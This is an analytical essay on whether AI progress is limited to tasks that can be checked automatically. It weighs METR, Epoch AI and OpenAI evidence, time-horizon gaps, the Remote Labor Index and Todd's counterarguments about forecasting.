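In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR tested this by including AI research tasks that depend on judgment alongside METR's longer software tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

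METR seems to have seen some improvement. Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two statements are compatible if the bar was a competent attempt rather than a design that a researcher would go on to use. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

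An earlier METR test shows the contrast within a single model. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tried, although it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

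*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes a similar test that Epoch AI ran with tasks from its own work. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of a colleague. None of the six recent models met that standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious weakness for any plan to let models grade each other. Models came closest to the standard on an analysis of a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

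Fable and Astra differ by 17 points on Epoch AI's own tasks, even though they roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This is probably both because the index misses something important to Epoch AI's daily work and because a handful of tasks at one small organisation is a noisy measure. An employer's standard is also stricter than that of most benchmarks, since a colleague may still have to redo a report that is four-fifths right.

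### Twelve minutes inside OpenAI

Naam makes the most quantitative case that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. He compares time horizons at an 80% success rate on benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report from their own staff's use of AI. For the leading model on 1 September 2026, he estimates a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

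When Naam matches the models on both sides, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, so three quarters of the larger gap came from comparing the companies' internal results with a stronger model. The matched comparison is fairer, and it implies a believable benchmark horizon of six to seven hours. Todd reports that METR's 80% horizon had already reached three hours by April.

The twelve-minute figure is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI announced that autumn. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) described where agents' performance remained uneven. One of its central figures, reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents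 finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), is that agents complete 46% of the tasks researchers delegate to them that would take a person two to four hours.

The success rate is part of the explanation. If agents inside OpenAI complete 46% of tasks of about three hours, their 50% horizon there is probably a little over two hours, more than ten times their 80% horizon. For GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the 50% horizon was about 5.5 times the 80% horizon. So success falls more gradually with task length inside OpenAI than on METR's tasks, and agents fail at a fair number of short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length.

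Some of those jobs may be impossible. A researcher can ask an agent to make a wrong idea work, or to find a bug in data it has no permission to open. Naam lists this among the criticisms he has received, and it could matter a lot. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour on possible tasks, with β = 1 in METR's formula, and that some share of tasks of every length is impossible for anyone.

| Impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
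|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 10% | 48 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 15% | 42 minutes | 3.75 minutes |
| 20% | 36 minutes | None |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon falls to a quarter of its original length, while the 50% horizon falls by less than a third. If 20% are impossible, even a perfect system would have no useful 80% horizon. This problem mostly doesn't affect METR's tasks, because METR normally has evidence that a task can be done before adding it to the collection.

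The two sides may also differ in whose time they count. METR times professionals who are new to the project. A researcher who delegates a task at OpenAI already knows the code, and might finish in 20 minutes what would take a newcomer two hours. If the internal figures use the researcher's pace, the same task counts as shorter, and so does the horizon. Uncertainty about METR's human times matters less, since ErnestScribbler found that it could shift horizons by a factor of about 2.3.

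Naam's two figures are therefore not quite comparable. The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate. GPT-6 Astra could reportedly complete tasks of about 40 hours, which implies a benchmark horizon roughly 18 times OpenAI's internal one, if the internal figure comes from a similar model. That is still a very large difference, and it would be strange to dismiss it as an artefact. People who pay for AI want it to work on the tasks they have, including vague ones. Two companies also report similar figures, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one company's methods.

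*Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on one of its models, supports the same conclusion. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI had taken over some parts of the work, with people still involved.

How this gap affects forecasts depends on whether it is stable. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and an 18-fold gap is just over four. If internal horizons double every 3.6 months, as the latest benchmark horizons reportedly do, real work is 15 to 18 months behind the benchmark. If they double every seven months, it is two and a half to three years behind. Naam argues that the gap is widening and neither estimate applies, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

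This is the most important part of his argument because it concerns the rate of improvement, not just the level. But it covers four months at one company, and the tasks were changing. OpenAI wrote in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work and succeeding more often. When an agent gets better, people give it vaguer and riskier jobs. Its success rate on "two-hour tasks" can then stay flat even though it would do far better on last spring's two-hour tasks. A company could settle this by keeping a fixed sample of real requests and running each new model on it.

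### Progress on work that people have to judge

AI agents' scores have also risen on work graded by human judges, which we would not expect if only checkable tasks were improving. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents' work on real paid freelance projects is judged at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

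The odds of success on the freelance projects rose about 27-fold in 13 months. On FrontierMath, where problems have definite answers, the success rate rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months, a 23-fold increase in the odds. Measured in log-odds, performance on the freelance projects improved roughly three quarters as fast as performance on FrontierMath. This comparison is rough because the same gain in ability can move one test's log-odds more than another's, but the strong form of the critics' claim would predict almost no improvement on the freelance projects, and the improvement was large. However, freelance projects come with a written brief, so the agent doesn't have to work out what the client ought to have wanted.

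*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study of medical diagnosis, a field far from code, that Microsoft published in Science in October 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before naming a disease. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

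These results are evidence against the claim that progress is confined to code and mathematics. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that progress is confined to tasks that can be checked automatically, because every case had a known diagnosis. A developer could train a model on thousands of old cases and reward it for each correct answer. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for treating a frightened patient who gives an incomplete history.

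Persuasion has no answer key either, and no program can determine from a message whether it will persuade someone. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. An experimenter can count donations afterwards, so a developer could in principle use them as a training reward, though it would be slow, noisy and rather worrying.

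Models also fail at some tasks that are easy to check. METR reports that time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes, even though anyone can see whether the coffee has been made. Whether a result can be checked evidently matters, but so do perception, physical skill and how much of the relevant knowledge people have written down.

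### Worse, or improving more slowly?

In *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* (December 2026), Todd accepts that models are worse at work that is hard to check, but argues that critics confuse being worse at something with improving slowly at it. He thinks AI is only "a couple of years behind" on these tasks and will soon do them as well as it now writes code.

One skill can lag behind another without improving more slowly. Suppose we could measure two skills on one scale. The skill that can be checked automatically stands at 4 and rises by one unit a year, while the other stands at 2. If both improve at the same rate, the second will always be two years behind. If the second improves at half the rate, it will be four years behind after four years and six years behind after eight. Today's scores are the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish them with a single measurement.

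Much of the evidence for narrowness comes from single measurements of this kind. Epoch AI's test of its own work and METR's verdict on Mythos 5 show that models fall short, but not how quickly the shortfall is changing. Most abilities that have been measured twice show improvement. METR's ratings for designing evaluations rose within a year, and scores on the Remote Labor Index rose very fast. Naam's figures from June to October are the main exception.

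Todd grants that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. Research taste is the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret the results. AI would need this skill, among others, to speed up its own development, so the concession weakens Todd's argument where it matters most for forecasts.

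ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, put a number on how much a slower rate would matter. The model, adapted from one by the AI Futures Project, splits research taste into two skills. One is predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale, which researchers can check by running them. The other is telling whether a rising score reflects anything of real value, which is much harder to check. If both skills improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, the model predicts AI that outperforms top experts in June 2027. If the harder skill improves by only half a standard deviation, the date moves to February 2029.

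A sixfold difference in the rate of improvement at one skill delays the forecast by 20 months. That is a long time for anyone preparing for such systems, but "AI can only do checkable tasks" suggests an indefinite delay. The half a standard deviation is an assumption, and the conclusion also depends on the rest of the model, in which fast progress at other skills makes up for much of the weakness.

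### Are Todd's examples benchmarks too?

Todd's case depends on showing that the hard-to-check skills really are improving quickly. The table gives his main examples and what each one measures.

| Example | What is measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Judging arguments in philosophy and AI safety | Agreement with experts' scores | Steady rise; on trend to match experts in early 2028 |
| Designing AI experiments | Computing power needed to reach a given result | Faster improvement from early 2026 |
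| Legal work | Share of realistic tasks completed | None in March 2026, about 16% in November |
| Creative writing | Readers' votes between two texts | Steady rise for the best models |
| AI for law firms | Spending | About threefold in 2026 |
| Books more than a quarter written by AI | Share of book revenue | Near zero in 2023, about 10% in 2026 |

The first four are benchmarks, or close to it. In the non-profit Redwood Research's test of philosophical judgment, experts score more than a thousand arguments, and the models' task is to give the same scores. The experts' scores work as an answer key, so a developer could reward a model for matching them. The test of experiment design measures research taste as an amount of computing power, which a program can record.

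Progress on the philosophy test is still evidence that models have become better at judging arguments, unless developers trained on it. (METR found that models did worse than people at a very similar task, but this is compatible with Todd's forecast, since he doesn't expect them to catch up until 2028.) But the examples can't be a fair sample of hard-to-check work, because the table includes only skills that somebody found a way to score.

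Benchmark makers add a further bias through the tasks they choose. METR says it mostly creates tasks that models can't yet do but might be able to do within one or two years. If its forecasts are right, scores on those tasks will rise quickly, regardless of how much models improve on the tasks it left out.

Sales and spending avoid these problems, but they don't directly measure how good the AI is. Firms may spend more on legal AI because it has improved, because competitors are buying it or because lawyers have only just heard of it. Todd estimates that books with substantial AI text make up about 20% of all books and 10% of revenue, so on average each earns about 44% as much as another book. Readers do pay for these books, but the figures don't show how much of the appeal came from the human author who planned and edited the text.

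His strongest testimony comes from Ken Griffin, a former sceptic who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds. In January 2026, Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage". Four months later, he said that AI agents were doing in hours or days work that had taken people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance weeks or months. Financial analysis requires many judgments that no program can check, such as what profit margin is realistic for a business. One employer's impression is weak evidence of how fast AI is improving, but it concerns real work rather than a test.

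Neither side can measure progress at a skill without some way to tell good work from bad, and any such method makes the skill at least partly checkable. Critics could therefore dismiss every example of progress as verifiable, which would make their claim impossible to disprove. To avoid this, they would have to say in advance which tasks they mean and accept expert judgment or later outcomes as the measure of success. METR's evaluation-design task meets these conditions well, because METR's staff can recognise a useful evaluation but couldn't write a program to do so.

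Todd also argues that tasks vary in how easily they can be checked, so the usual training methods still work on harder-to-check tasks but take longer. The arithmetic of the unreliable judge supports this argument as long as the judge's mistakes are random, but less so when they follow a pattern. Epoch AI found one such pattern, that models prefer their own work to better human work.

### What has changed since the argument about perception

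In 2018 Marcus attributed deep learning's success in vision and speech to how well those problems suited it. The argument that today's gains are confined to tasks that can be checked automatically has the same form. Progress is fastest where feedback is plentiful, and automatic checkers now provide the feedback that labelled photographs provided then. In both periods, critics were right that a high score on tasks with plentiful feedback was weak evidence of how well a system would do on others.

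A network that won the ImageNet contest couldn't read a sentence. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.2, which is near the top of the capability rankings, does freelance projects, answers questions about hummingbird anatomy and carries out research tasks badly but recognisably. The claim that progress is narrow is now about how quickly different abilities improve within one system, rather than what a system can do at all. That is harder to observe, and practice on one kind of task could help with another. Todd argues that models already carry over skills from checkable work to less checkable work.

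Critics in 2017 could also name specific tasks outside perception and see whether AI learned them. Language was one, and AI's progress on it settled the argument within a few years. The set of tasks that are hard to check is less fixed, because it changes whenever someone devises a new way to score one. Not long ago, for example, legal work would have counted as a matter of expert judgment.

Progress on the favoured tasks also matters more this time because AI research relies on code and mathematics, whereas better image labelling did not help anyone design a better neural network. Todd thinks that discovering a more efficient learning algorithm is probably a verifiable task itself, and that such an algorithm could then learn hard-to-check skills from far fewer examples. In that case, even strictly narrow progress could lead to general progress. Naam's internal figures and METR's unused evaluation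 designs are reasons to doubt this, because much of research consists of deciding what to try and noticing when a good score is meaningless.
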